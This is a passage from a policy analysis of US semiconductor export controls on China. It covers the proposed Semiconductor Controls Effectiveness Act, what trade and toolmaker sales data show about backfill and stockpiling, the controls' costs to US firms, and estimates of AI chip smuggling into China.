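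The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already requires BIS to report to Congress each year on, among other things, how the controls address security threats, how they affect American technological leadership, and how consistent other countries' controls are with them. On paper, this covers much of what later bills ask for. But BIS would be evaluating its own work, and the measures it tracks most readily are counts of activity. One figure it gave GAO rose from 1,403 in 2013 to 1,846 in 2023. That figure combines seizures, detained shipments and warning letters with cases that led to criminal or administrative charges, so a year with more warning letters and fewer prosecutions could look like an improvement.

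Outside researchers cannot check much of this, because the law generally keeps license applications confidential. Senior members of Congress have more access. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the leading Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, invoked a statutory power to make the administration hand over information about its enforcement of the AI chip controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute*, 2026).

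### A bill that would require a verdict on each control

In April 2026 Representatives Greg Stanton, an Arizona Democrat, and Darrell Issa, a California Republican, introduced H.R. 8287, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would give the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report on the controls' results, in coordination with BIS and the director of national intelligence. The report would be public, with a classified annex if necessary. The bill requires only one report, while another bill, H.R. 5287, proposes recurring ones.

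The bill requires an inventory of every US control on chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China, and answers to the same questions about each one. Existing data could support much better answers to some of these questions than to others.

| Question about each control | Evidence that exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| What does it restrict, since when, and is it a technology, end-use or end-user control? | Published rules | Very little |
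| What was its original goal? | Rule texts and official statements | A single goal, where officials gave several |
| Do allies have the same control? | Allied laws and control lists | How allies apply them |
| How has it affected US companies' revenue and market share? | Company accounts, trade data | Sales they would have made without it |
| How has it affected China's chip industry? | Company accounts, trade data | Growth that would have happened without it |
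| How has it affected China's ability to buy and make advanced chips? | Customs records, chips on sale | Smuggled chips, output, defect rates |
| How has it affected Chinese AI? | Published models, estimates of computing capacity | Computing rented abroad, the role of other causes |
| How has it affected China's military, intelligence and surveillance? | Some purchase records, classified intelligence | Whether better chips would have made a difference |
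| How will it affect long-term US leadership? | Research spending, market share | Results that lie years ahead |
| Can China get comparable items elsewhere, and from whom? | Product specifications, rivals' sales | Performance in a working factory |
| Has it achieved its stated security objective? | Everything above | An agreed standard of success |

Analysts could fill in the first two rows, and most of the third, from public documents. That inventory would be useful on its own because the controls are spread across many separate rules. For the later rows, existing data mostly describe what happened, while the bill calls for the "impact" of each control. It does not define impact or require a comparison with what would have happened without the control. A report could therefore satisfy the bill with a before-and-after comparison, which can get the direction of the effect wrong.

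Representative Greg Stanton's case for the bill relies on such a comparison. In remarks his office published in *Stanton-Led Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act Passes House Foreign Affairs Committee Unanimously*, he said that China's drive for self-reliance had accelerated since 2022 and that its chip companies were growing rapidly. These trends are good reasons to commission a study, but they don't show that the controls caused the growth.

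One of the bill's best questions is where lost American revenue went. If US toolmakers lost sales to Tokyo Electron, the control mainly moved business to an ally and China still got its machines, but if they lost sales to Chinese toolmakers, the control may have helped China's industry. Company accounts show total sales by country, and the House Select Committee on China has already collected figures from equipment makers. But to identify a replacement sale, an analyst would need to know what a particular Chinese factory had planned to buy and what it bought instead. Suppliers have some of that information, but the bill only tells the State Department to "engage" them and gives it no extra money or power to demand records.

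Judging controls one at a time creates another problem, because many of them overlap. Suppose the Chinese foundry SMIC would buy 100 etching tools if it could, but two rules each prohibit the sale, one because SMIC is on the Entity List and the other because the factory makes advanced chips. If the government dropped only one rule, SMIC would still get no tools. An evaluator who measured each rule separately would therefore find that neither had any effect, and could recommend dropping both, even though together they stop 100 sales. The State Department could avoid this mistake by also assessing related rules as a group, but the bill does not require it.

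The bill requires the department to measure each control against the goal stated when BIS first imposed it, so an administration could not justify a failed control by giving it a new purpose afterward. But the stated goal is not always the real one. The law firm Miller Chevalier observed in its *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) that the government was increasingly using export controls as a foreign policy tool. A control used as leverage could succeed in negotiations and still fail the bill's test, which covers only its national security objective.

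### Who would write the verdict, and whether anyone will

Giving the job to the State Department's intelligence bureau puts only modest distance between the evaluation and BIS, because BIS would help coordinate the report and the State Department itself reviews license applications and votes on additions to the Entity List. The bill also states, before any study, that the controls "have impacted" China's military modernization, chip industry and AI development.

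Industry would have a large part in the work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade group, had called in 2025 for a full evaluation of the controls. Stanton told the committee that no assessment was possible without the industry's input, since chip companies deal directly with Chinese customers. He is right that they know things no government database contains, but they also stand to gain more than anyone from a finding that a control has failed. The bill calls for a list of controls that have failed to constrain China while doing disproportionate harm to American industry, and companies will have plenty of evidence of that harm. The bill also requires the department to consult other agencies, academics and think tanks, which would help only if they can see the data behind the companies' claims.

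The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 on 22 April 2026, after adopting one of Stanton's two amendments and rejecting the other, according to its *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026). At the same session, the committee voted 36 to 8 for a bill to impose new restrictions on chipmaking equipment. The evaluation could not have informed that vote, since it would arrive almost a year after the first bill became law. The committee also approved bills to modernize BIS's computer systems and station more export control officers abroad, both of which address weaknesses auditors had found.

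The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker page, *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026), lists two Republican and four Democratic cosponsors and no action after the committee vote as of June. That month, Stanton offered the bill's text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, as the version filed with the U.S. House shows.

That attempt seems to have failed. The House allowed votes on 320 amendments and passed its defense bill 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists amendments for the floor alphabetically and has no entry where Stanton's would appear. By 8 December the defense bill reportedly included the AI Overwatch Act and two other export-control measures. Congress was therefore close to passing new controls without the study that a House committee had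 unanimously supported.

### What other governments publish

*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), a report from the think tank CSIS, took up part of the question about allies that GAO had put off. It surveyed the export control powers of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. It examined controls on listed items, end users, end uses and services separately, along with the gaps between allied and American systems. A government with no legal power to stop its engineers from servicing a Chinese factory cannot match an American ban on servicing, however willing it is. But a government may not use the powers it has, so a legal survey can reveal some kinds of misalignment but cannot confirm alignment. The STRIDE Act, another bill before Congress, addresses coordination with allies more directly.

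The European Commission publishes an annual report on the EU's controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It draws on national authorities' figures for licenses, refusals, values and destinations. The totals cover everything from chemicals to encryption, so they show little about chipmaking equipment alone. Refusal figures are also hard to interpret, as in the United States, because they leave out companies that never applied. The EU regulation that requires the report also requires the Commission to evaluate the regulation itself between September 2026 and September 2028. That would be a good time to examine the controls' results, though the regulation covers far more than semiconductors.

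The Dutch government explains new chip controls in letters to parliament. The letters are valuable evidence of what the government intended and which machines it meant to cover, and they let members of parliament question the minister, but they do not measure the controls' results. The United Kingdom publishes regular licensing statistics and an annual report on its export controls, which show decisions by destination. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan publish their control lists and rule changes, so outsiders can compare coverage more easily than enforcement or effect. None of these governments appears to have published a study of how far its controls have held back Chinese chipmaking.

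Part of the reason is that allied governments often avoid saying that China is the target. The Dutch trade minister's letter to parliament announcing the lithography controls in March 2023 did not name China. The test in H.R. 8287, which compares a control's results with its stated objective, would be hard to apply to such a policy. An American evaluator could still estimate how many machines the Dutch control kept out of China, but would be judging the control by Washington's goal.

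## What do trade and company sales figures show?

China bought far more foreign chipmaking equipment after the October 2022 rules than before them, and American toolmakers' sales to China also grew. US exports of chips to China fell. These findings come from customs records and company accounts, with some detail from license counts. Each source leaves out part of the trade, and the gaps are large enough to affect conclusions about whether allied companies took over sales that American companies had to give up.

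### What each source counts

If Lam Research builds an etching tool in Malaysia and ships it to a chip factory in Shanghai, Malaysian customs records an export to China, but US customs records nothing because the machine was never in the United States. BIS's license statistics include the sale only if Lam had to apply for a license. Lam's published accounts include the price in its revenue from China but don't identify the machine or the buyer.

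Customs agencies classify goods with an international list of codes called the Harmonized System. Countries share only the first six digits of each code, so comparisons between exporters have to use broad categories. Code 848620 covers machines for making semiconductor devices, including both controlled lithography machines and etching tools for decades-old chips. Code 854231 covers processors and controllers, from AI chips to the controller in a washing machine. If controlled chips made up a tenth of a country's exports to China under that code, a rule that stopped them all would reduce the total by 10%, and growth in sales of other chips could hide that drop.

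The U.S. Census Bureau's *Data by Export Control Classification Number* gives the yearly value of US exports by control category, product code, destination and license type. *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, by Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues, matches the items under US control to ten-digit product codes. Neither source covers machines exported from the Netherlands or Japan.

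US customs figures also exclude American companies' shipments from abroad, which have become the larger part of the equipment trade. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* (late 2024) compared the equipment that Applied Materials, Lam and KLA sold in China with the equipment exported from the United States to China. Sales were 1.1 times exports in 2016, 1.5 times in 2020 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the change began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods leaving the United States. In 2020 the chief executive of KLA, which also has factories in Israel and Singapore, told investors that a new rule would affect only the tools made in California.

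Export data can also obscure chip sales to China. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, so a processor shipped directly from there to a Chinese buyer counts as a Taiwanese export. If it goes to Singapore first, Taiwan may record Singapore as the destination, and only Singapore's records could show that it went on to China.

As Estevez described, license counts are incomplete because companies do not apply when they expect a refusal. Even complete counts of applications can support very different conclusions. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on China, gives the results of two toolmakers' applications to supply SMIC and its affiliates between January 2021 and late 2024.

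| Result | One toolmaker | Another toolmaker | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 110 | 39 | 149 |
| Denied | 22 | 5 | 27 |
| Returned without action | 32 | 13 | 45 |
| Still pending | 32 | 9 | 41 |
| Total | 196 | 66 | 262 |

BIS approved 57% of all these applications, which was 67% of those it had finished processing and 85% of those it either approved or denied. These figures don't show how much the machines were worth or what they could do, and the committee thought BIS very likely had approved no advanced equipment. The figures also omit most of what ASML sold to SMIC, because machines shipped from the Netherlands generally need no US license.

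Company accounts include goods wherever the company made them, so they are the best source on who earned the money. They are less useful for measuring what China's own chip companies bought, because toolmakers report revenue by the location of the customer's factory, and "China" therefore includes plants there that belong to Samsung and SK Hynix. The totals also mix new machines with repairs and spare parts, and companies' fiscal years end in different months.

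### What Bonnet and colleagues measured

Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, used customs data to estimate how US rules changed trade with China. They work at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house research service. Their data cover monthly exports from the United States, the EU, Japan, Malaysia, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, starting in January 2017 and ending no later than August 2024. They followed 32 product codes: 17 for equipment, 13 for chips and other finished products, and two for wafers. The codes are coarse enough to include general vacuum pumps and solar cells.

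They matched these exports to four China-wide US rules, dated June 2020, August 2022, October 2022 and November 2023. They left out additions to the Entity List. A later version, *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), has the same main results: US chip exports fell, and equipment exports from the EU, Japan and Singapore rose.

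The researchers compared controlled goods bound for China with the same goods bound for other countries and with chip-industry goods that the rules did not cover. They did this to separate the effect of the rules from the effects of a pandemic, a chip shortage and a Chinese building boom. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the method.

| Sales after the rule, as a multiple of sales before | To China | To other countries | China relative to other countries |
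|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled machines | 1.80 | 1.20 | 1.80 ÷ 1.20 = 1.50 |
| Uncontrolled chip-industry goods | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.25 ÷ 1.00 = 1.25 |

Sales of controlled machines to China rose by 80%. But demand for those machines rose everywhere, and China was buying more of everything for its chip industry. After allowing for both, the estimated effect of the rule is a rise of 20% (1.50 ÷ 1.25 = 1.20). Economists call this method a triple difference. The actual study compares all products, destinations and months at once and produces a coefficient on a logarithmic scale. A coefficient of 0.508, for example, means a rise of e^0.508 − 1, or 66%.

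The method assumes that without the rules, controlled goods bound for China would have followed the same trend as the comparison goods. Bonnet and colleagues found no significant difference in the trends during the ten months before the rules. This supports the assumption, but it cannot rule out a Chinese buying campaign that started at about the same time as the rules and concentrated on the same machines. They name Chinese industrial policy as a possible cause of such a campaign.

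They also could not rule out this possibility statistically, because allowing for monthly changes in Chinese demand for each product would have absorbed the effect they were trying to measure. When they allowed for monthly changes in demand for broader groups of products instead, the estimated increase in equipment exports from countries other than the United States fell from 66% to about 37%. The increase was still statistically significant, but its size clearly depends on what one assumes about Chinese demand.

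The study also assumes that the rules did not change sales to other countries. CSIS thinks they did, because chipmakers equipped factories in places such as Taiwan, South Korea and the United States with some advanced tools they would otherwise have bought for China. If so, the rules raised sales in the comparison countries, and the study understates the growth in allied sales to China.

### Which countries' exports changed

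| Exporter | Equipment exports to China | Chip exports to China |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No significant change | Down 22% to 36% |
| European Union | Up 139% | No significant change |
| Japan | Up 65% | No significant change |
| Singapore | Up 94% | Up 37% |
| South Korea and Malaysia | No significant change | No significant change |
| Taiwan | Down 38% | Down 26% |

These are Bonnet and colleagues' estimates of the change due to the US rules, using the usual 5% standard of significance for countries other than the United States. The fall in US chip exports is less certain than the range suggests. Their preferred method gives a fall of 22%, with a margin of error from a 39% fall to no change. The 36% figure comes from a method that counts only months with some trade.

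An export tax of about 4% would have caused the same 22% fall in US export sales, assuming that a 1% rise in cost reduces sales by 5%. This estimate is low for a policy that banned the sale of Nvidia's best chips. The product codes combine a few banned chips with many that companies could still sell freely, so the estimate is not accurate for either group.

Taiwan's decline probably includes American losses. Bonnet and colleagues attribute it to Taiwan's close ties with the US chip industry, which include making Nvidia's processors. They treat Singapore as a trading hub and a producer of less sophisticated machines, and in their May version they describe the controls as "benefiting competing exporters". But the American companies KLA and Applied Materials both build tools in Singapore, so some of Singapore's 94% increase may come from American companies supplying China from there. That would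 also help explain why equipment exports from the United States did not rise significantly.

Most of the 139% European increase is probably not backfill (foreign sales that replace sales a control has stopped). ASML probably accounts for much of the increase, and its lithography machines could not have replaced the American etching tools that Chinese factories could no longer buy. The increase more likely reflects China's expansion of older kinds of chip production, or purchases ahead of expected Dutch controls. Japan's 65% increase is better evidence of backfill because Tokyo Electron competes directly with Applied Materials and Lam, though Japanese companies also had reason to expect customers to buy early.

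Bonnet and colleagues found that the October 2022 rule raised equipment exports from the six non-US suppliers by 28% and the November 2023 rule raised them by 74%. Their more convincing explanation for the larger increase is that Chinese factories feared further Western controls and hurried to buy. They also suggest that the later rule covered more, but they describe it as including controls on high-bandwidth memory and 140 additions to the Entity List, which BIS adopted in December 2024, after their data end. The Netherlands also restricted more lithography machines in late 2023, so the 74% may reflect the response to Dutch rules as much as American ones.

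They also tested whether goods were being rerouted through Southeast Asia. US exports to the region did not change significantly, but the other suppliers' equipment exports there grew about half as fast as their exports to China. Some of that equipment may have continued to China, and some may have gone to new factories in the region. The researchers did not trace where it went.

Using data from the research firm TechInsights, Bonnet and colleagues report that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023. They think the likely cause is new factories that China had planned and subsidized for years. This part of the study has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the share would have risen faster without the controls. It also counts all chips together, so a large gain could come from older chips even if China made few advanced ones.

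### What the toolmakers sold

The House Select Committee on China obtained sales figures from the five largest toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, ASML and Tokyo Electron. The companies sold $38 billion of equipment and services to China in fiscal 2024, 66% more than in 2022. China's share of their worldwide revenue rose by more than half, to 39%. Their sales outside China can also be estimated from these figures.

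| Five toolmakers together | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to China | About $23 billion | $38 billion |
| Sales to other countries | About $69 billion | About $59 billion |
| China's share | About 25% | 39% |

China's spending rose by about $15 billion while the rest of the world's fell by about $9 billion. Part of the increase in China's share therefore reflects weaker demand elsewhere. The toolmakers' sales to China made up for a slump in other markets while their home governments were tightening controls.

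CSIS found the same pattern over a longer period. Revenue in China grew faster than revenue elsewhere for the three American toolmakers in every year from 2016 to 2024 (the 2024 figure is an estimate). ASML and two Japanese companies, Tokyo Electron and the test-equipment maker Advantest, also did better in China than in the rest of the world. These figures show that the controls did not close the Chinese market to American toolmakers, but the companies might have sold even more without them.

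To find out whether foreign rivals gained from the controls, the committee looked at sales to "restricted" Chinese companies, meaning those on any of three US government lists, not all of which limit exports. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American toolmakers' sales to companies that were on a list at the time fell by 56%, to $786 million. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's sales to such companies more than tripled, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion respectively.

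The American companies lost about $1 billion of sales while ASML and Tokyo Electron gained at least $2.8 billion, but these figures are weak evidence of large-scale backfill. ASML made most of the non-American sales, mainly of machines that American companies do not offer. Tokyo Electron made most of the sales that could have replaced American tools, and its total for 2024 was only slightly larger than the American loss. Additions to the lists can also inflate the gains. The memory maker YMTC joined the Entity List in December 2022, so a Japanese company that sold it the same amount every year would show a jump in "restricted" sales in 2023.

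The committee's other measure avoids this problem by applying the lists of February 2025 to every year. By this measure, two of the American toolmakers earned 20% of their worldwide revenue from listed companies in 2024, about the same as the 19% that ASML and Tokyo Electron together earned. But only 2% of the two American companies' revenue came from companies already listed when they bought the equipment, compared with 9% for ASML and Tokyo Electron.

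Lam's case suggests that American toolmakers made up for some of their lost sales by selling to different Chinese buyers, rather than losing that business to allied or Chinese toolmakers. Lam's sales to companies already on a list fell by about $900 million between 2023 and 2024, while its sales to all companies on the February 2025 lists rose from $1.7 billion to $3.7 billion. Chinese companies that the US government had not yet listed were buying in place of those it had, and the committee suspected that some of them were doing the same job for Huawei as the listed companies. The committee did not allege that Lam broke any law.

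Foreign companies still supplied at least 85% of the equipment bought in China in 2023, according to three estimates. CSIS estimated Chinese toolmakers' share at 9.6%, and the financial research firm Bernstein put it at 15%. The committee's estimate was 14%, up from 6% in 2020. However, these estimates may miss equipment that Huawei's subsidiaries make for its own network of factories, since Huawei does not publish those figures.

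The committee's data end in March and April 2025. By then, sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron to listed companies were running below their 2024 level but above their 2022 level. BIS had listed several of their largest Chinese customers in December 2024, and the committee could not tell whether the two companies had reduced deliveries or only postponed them.

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese chipmakers have had good reason to buy machines before they need them, because US officials said they would update the controls every year and the allied governments announced some of their rules months in advance. CSIS thinks this early buying is the most likely reason for the toolmakers' growth in China. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, another Dutch toolmaker, told investors that Chinese customers would probably soon buy less while they dealt with the equipment they already had.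 CSIS took this to mean that many machines had not yet been installed.

ASML's sales around the 2023 Dutch export rule show this effect. The Dutch government announced the rule in March and restricted ASML's three most capable DUV immersion models late in the year. The House Select Committee on China reported the share of ASML's machines that went to China in each fiscal year.

| ASML machines sold to China, as a share of all it sold | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
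|---|---|---|---|
| DUV immersion machines | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Older "dry" machines | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography machines | 29% | 44% | 59% |

The rise to 45% in 2023 is consistent with customers knowing that a rule was coming. The rise to 70% came after the rule took effect, when Chinese orders for two of the restricted models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, had already dropped to zero. But orders for a less capable model, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024 because the Netherlands still allowed its sale to most Chinese factories.

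The Dutch rule changed which machines China bought and left it with a less efficient way of making some advanced chips. How much the rule achieved depends on how well the NXT:1980i can replace the two restricted models. The committee says it can make chips at the seven-nanometer generation, though probably with a lower share of working chips. Counting only the restricted models would miss this substitution and suggest that the rule had worked completely, while counting all immersion machines would miss the lost efficiency and suggest that it had failed.

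The shares exaggerate the change in China's purchases. Customers elsewhere were buying less equipment, which would raise China's share even if it bought no more than before. China's share of machines also overstates its share of revenue, because immersion and dry machines cost much less than the EUV machines that ASML sells to other countries. In 2024, China accounted for 59% of the lithography machines ASML sold but 36% of its sales revenue.

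Purchases made early for fear of export controls can mislead evaluators who look at only part of the period. Suppose a Chinese factory planned to buy ten machines a year from 2023 to 2026 but, fearing a ban, buys 20 a year in 2023 and 2024 and none after that. It still buys the 40 machines it planned to buy. But an evaluator who studied only the first two years would find that the threat of controls had doubled its purchases, and one who studied only the last two would find that controls had stopped them.

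Bonnet and colleagues' data stop in August 2024, so they cover only the first part of such a cycle. Their 66% figure therefore includes both machines that China would never have bought without the rules and machines that it would have bought later anyway. The second part may have begun soon afterward. ASML expected China to provide only a little over a quarter of its system sales in 2025, and in the first quarter China's share of its revenue was 24%. That drop is weak evidence that the controls had started to work, since ASML's customers had already stockpiled machines.

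Adding up several years of purchases would remove some of the distortion. The number of machines in use would be more informative still, but sales figures cannot provide it because they count machines still in crates as well as those making chips.

### What the controls have cost American companies

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, provides the best-known estimate of the costs. It covers 250 cases between 2010 and 2022 in which the US government put an American supplier's Chinese customers on a restricted list, affecting 156 suppliers in all. From ten days before the announcement to 20 days after it, the suppliers' shares lost about 2.5% on average, relative to what general market movements would have predicted. The losses averaged $857 million per supplier and totaled $130 billion.

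That total covers suppliers in many industries and concerns restrictions on particular customers, not the countrywide rules of October 2022, so it does not measure the cost of the chip controls, though it is sometimes used that way. It also reflects expectations that investors formed within a few weeks of the news. They may have overestimated the damage, given how well toolmakers later did in China, or underestimated it.

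Company accounts show that suppliers' revenue, profitability and employment fell relative to similar companies in the three years after a customer was listed, although their capital spending did not fall significantly. Suppliers also went further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with Chinese customers that were not on any list, probably because they feared that those customers would resell the goods or be listed next. They did not find replacement customers at home or in allied countries.

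This last finding seems to contradict what toolmakers tell their investors. Peter Wennink, then chief executive of ASML, said that if China could not build chip factories, others would build them elsewhere, and ASML's outlook for 2030 would hardly change. KLA's chief executive made a similar argument. The finding and the executives' argument can both be true because Crosignani and colleagues counted customer relationships across many industries. A toolmaker that already supplies TSMC and Samsung can sell them more machines without gaining a customer. Makers of more ordinary electronics have less reason to expect orders from other countries to replace the ones they lose.

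Controls may also hurt parts of a company's business that they do not restrict. Basker and Kamal (2026), in *CTRL+EXP+DEL*, used confidential US export records to study the 2014 restrictions on exports to Russia. The affected companies exported less of other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. Russia was a much smaller market for American technology than China is, so the effects of controls on exports to China may differ in size.

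The evidence on research spending is weaker, because the most prominent figure comes from a model. ITIF (2025), a Washington think tank on technology policy, estimated that if American chip companies lost the entire Chinese market at once, their research spending would fall by about 24%, or $14 billion a year, compared with the status quo, and the industry would have more than 80,000 fewer jobs. This is a reasonable warning about a complete break, but it does not measure what the controls have done so far, and the toolmakers' Chinese revenue rose between 2022 and 2024.

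### Who gained the lost sales

The industry's main argument is that lost sales will weaken American toolmakers in the long run. CSIS's *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* makes this argument in detail. It says Chinese factories came to see American suppliers as unreliable because the United States restricted its toolmakers more than its allies restricted theirs, and that the factories began replacing American tools in their production lines with Chinese, Japanese or European ones.

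Crosignani and colleagues found support for both halves of that argument. Chinese companies on the restricted lists formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and their existing suppliers outside the United States earned more. The study does not report how the lost American sales divided between the two groups. For chipmaking equipment, the figures for 2022 to 2024 suggest that allied companies gained more in dollars, since Chinese toolmakers started with such small sales. But the Chinese gains may be harder to reverse, because a factory that has spent a year fitting a Chinese tool into its production line has little reason to remove it when US rules change.

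CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* replies to Marco Macchiavelli, one of Crosignani's co-authors, that lost sales are the wrong measure. It accepts that controls reduce profits but argues that a company's position relative to its competitors matters instead. On this view, the real damage comes when foreign competitors take the lost sales, so the remedy is to get allies to impose the same controls. Japan's 65% increase in equipment exports fits this argument, which would also count against American controls in any field where allies decline to follow.

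Another reply is that China would have tried to replace American tools even without the controls. CSIS's *True Impact* study points to a 2006 government plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology and to a detailed 2015 roadmap. Under the roadmap, Chinese companies were to supply half of the equipment for 90- to 32-nanometer production by 2020 and 30% of the equipment for 20- to 14-nanometer production by 2025. The roadmap also called for Chinese DUV immersion machines by 2025 and EUV machines by 2030. The toolmaker Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the first countrywide controls. China also came to dominate the production of solar cells, and of the machines that make them, without US controls prompting it to do so.

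The controls may still have made China try harder to build up its own chip industry, and the same study contains good evidence that they did. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE from American chips. China's leaders saw this as a turning point, and the central government told local officials to do everything in their power to support the chip industry. In 2019 YMTC began removing American technology from its supply chain, an effort that reportedly occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers. YMTC did this because it feared future US controls, although no significant ones applied to it at the time.

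The research budgets of Chinese toolmakers offer a partial test of how much the later rules added. CSIS figures from the eight largest listed companies show that research spending grew very quickly both before and after October 2022, but that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 rules had set off a boom, growth should have sped up. CSIS suggests that Chinese interest in home-made tools was already close to its limit by then and that the new rules made foreign parts and expertise harder to get. It also suggests that Chinese factories were so busy stockpiling foreign machines that they had less need of Chinese ones, an explanation the sales figures support equally well. If so, Chinese toolmakers will see their largest gains only once the stockpiles run down.

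## How many controlled chips reach China anyway?

Smugglers probably moved several hundred thousand controlled AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but nobody has a count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate, equivalent to the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. From the low end of that range to the high end, diverted chips go from supplementing what China makes and buys legally to being its main source of AI computing.

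Evaluators need to know how many controlled chips reach China to interpret Chinese successes in AI. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) reports that of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips. The rest were presumably trained on foreign chips, some of which Chinese companies had bought while sales were still legal. Stricter enforcement could have slowed the developers if most of the foreign chips were smuggled, but more inspectors would have changed little if most were bought legally before the rules took effect.

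No single party sees a chip's whole route to its final user. Nvidia sells to companies that build servers, which sell to data centers and cloud companies, so Nvidia may never deal with the final user. US officials see license applications, but for years a nominally Singaporean company could buy AI chips without a license.

### Evidence from courts, sellers and shipments

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, started by listing a dozen alleged schemes from court cases and press investigations, involving about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. This unit compares chips by their speed at 8-bit arithmetic, so a newer B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s and an older A100 as about a third of one. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The other concerns Megaspeed,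 a Singapore cloud company.

A count based on known cases could be too low or too high. It leaves out every shipment that investigators missed, but it may include chips that never reached China, and courts have yet to rule on many of the allegations. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that most of the servers went to China but explicitly trace only $510 million of them there. Counting only what defendants have admitted would give a far lower total, since the one plea deal that Epoch AI cites covers 1,776 H100s.

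The number of cases also depends on how hard officials look. In November 2026, the Departments of Commerce and Justice (2026) reported charges against 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These charges could reflect more smuggling, better enforcement or both.

To estimate the total from known cases, Epoch AI had to guess what share of smuggling is detected. Its central guess was 25%, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and its range ran from 10% to 80% (or 60%, according to a note in the same report). This gave a central estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, which implies that roughly 130,000 of the 282,000 in the known cases reached China. Starting from the same 130,000, the total would be about 160,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 1.3 million at 10%. Senator Tom Cotton called the Megaspeed affair "just the tip of the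 iceberg", according to Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*. He may be right, but nobody has measured the detection rate.

Sellers inside China are a second source of evidence, because they need to find customers and Chinese law does not forbid them to trade in these chips. In the summer of 2024, the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. CNAS (2025) used sellers' listings to estimate a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though it called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

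Analysts then multiply the number of sellers by the number of chips each one handles. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Multiplying the low figures gives fewer than 8,000 chips, and multiplying the high ones gives 1.8 million. The method overcounts if sellers exaggerate or several advertise the same stock, and it undercounts imports that companies arrange themselves, which Epoch AI guessed account for about 18% of the trade.

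Prices are better evidence of what the controls cost Chinese buyers than of how many chips reach China. One broker reportedly handled an order for 2,400 H100s worth $120 million, or $50,000 each. Epoch AI's figures for another case work out to $25,000 per H100 at the manufacturer's price. For that buyer, the controls had about the same effect as a 100% tax. The Financial Times reported more than $1 billion of smuggled chips between April and July 2025. Because of the markup, dividing that sum by the manufacturer's price could give nearly twice the true number of chips.

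China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The $3.2 billion gap is consistent with smuggling, since Chinese importers have little reason to hide the goods from their own customs service. But two countries' records often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, and not every server contains controlled chips. The comparison also misses goods that neither country recorded as servers or that took another route.

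The best evidence would be the sales records of every company in the supply chain, matched by serial number. Investigators can demand such records, but a seller's files usually end with its own customer, so they tend to miss later transfers.

### What the estimates add up to

In October 2023, CNAS estimated that Chinese buyers could smuggle thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year. Its 2025 report put the 2024 figure between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extended that estimate into 2025. Epoch AI compared all three estimates on a common scale, with 90% ranges in brackets.

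| Estimate | Years | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.29 million) |

The three medians agree fairly well, but this is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. ChinaTalk's figure starts from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI took several of its assumptions about sellers from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller handles, all three estimates are wrong in the same direction. The court cases are the main independent evidence, and most of that evidence comes from two cases.

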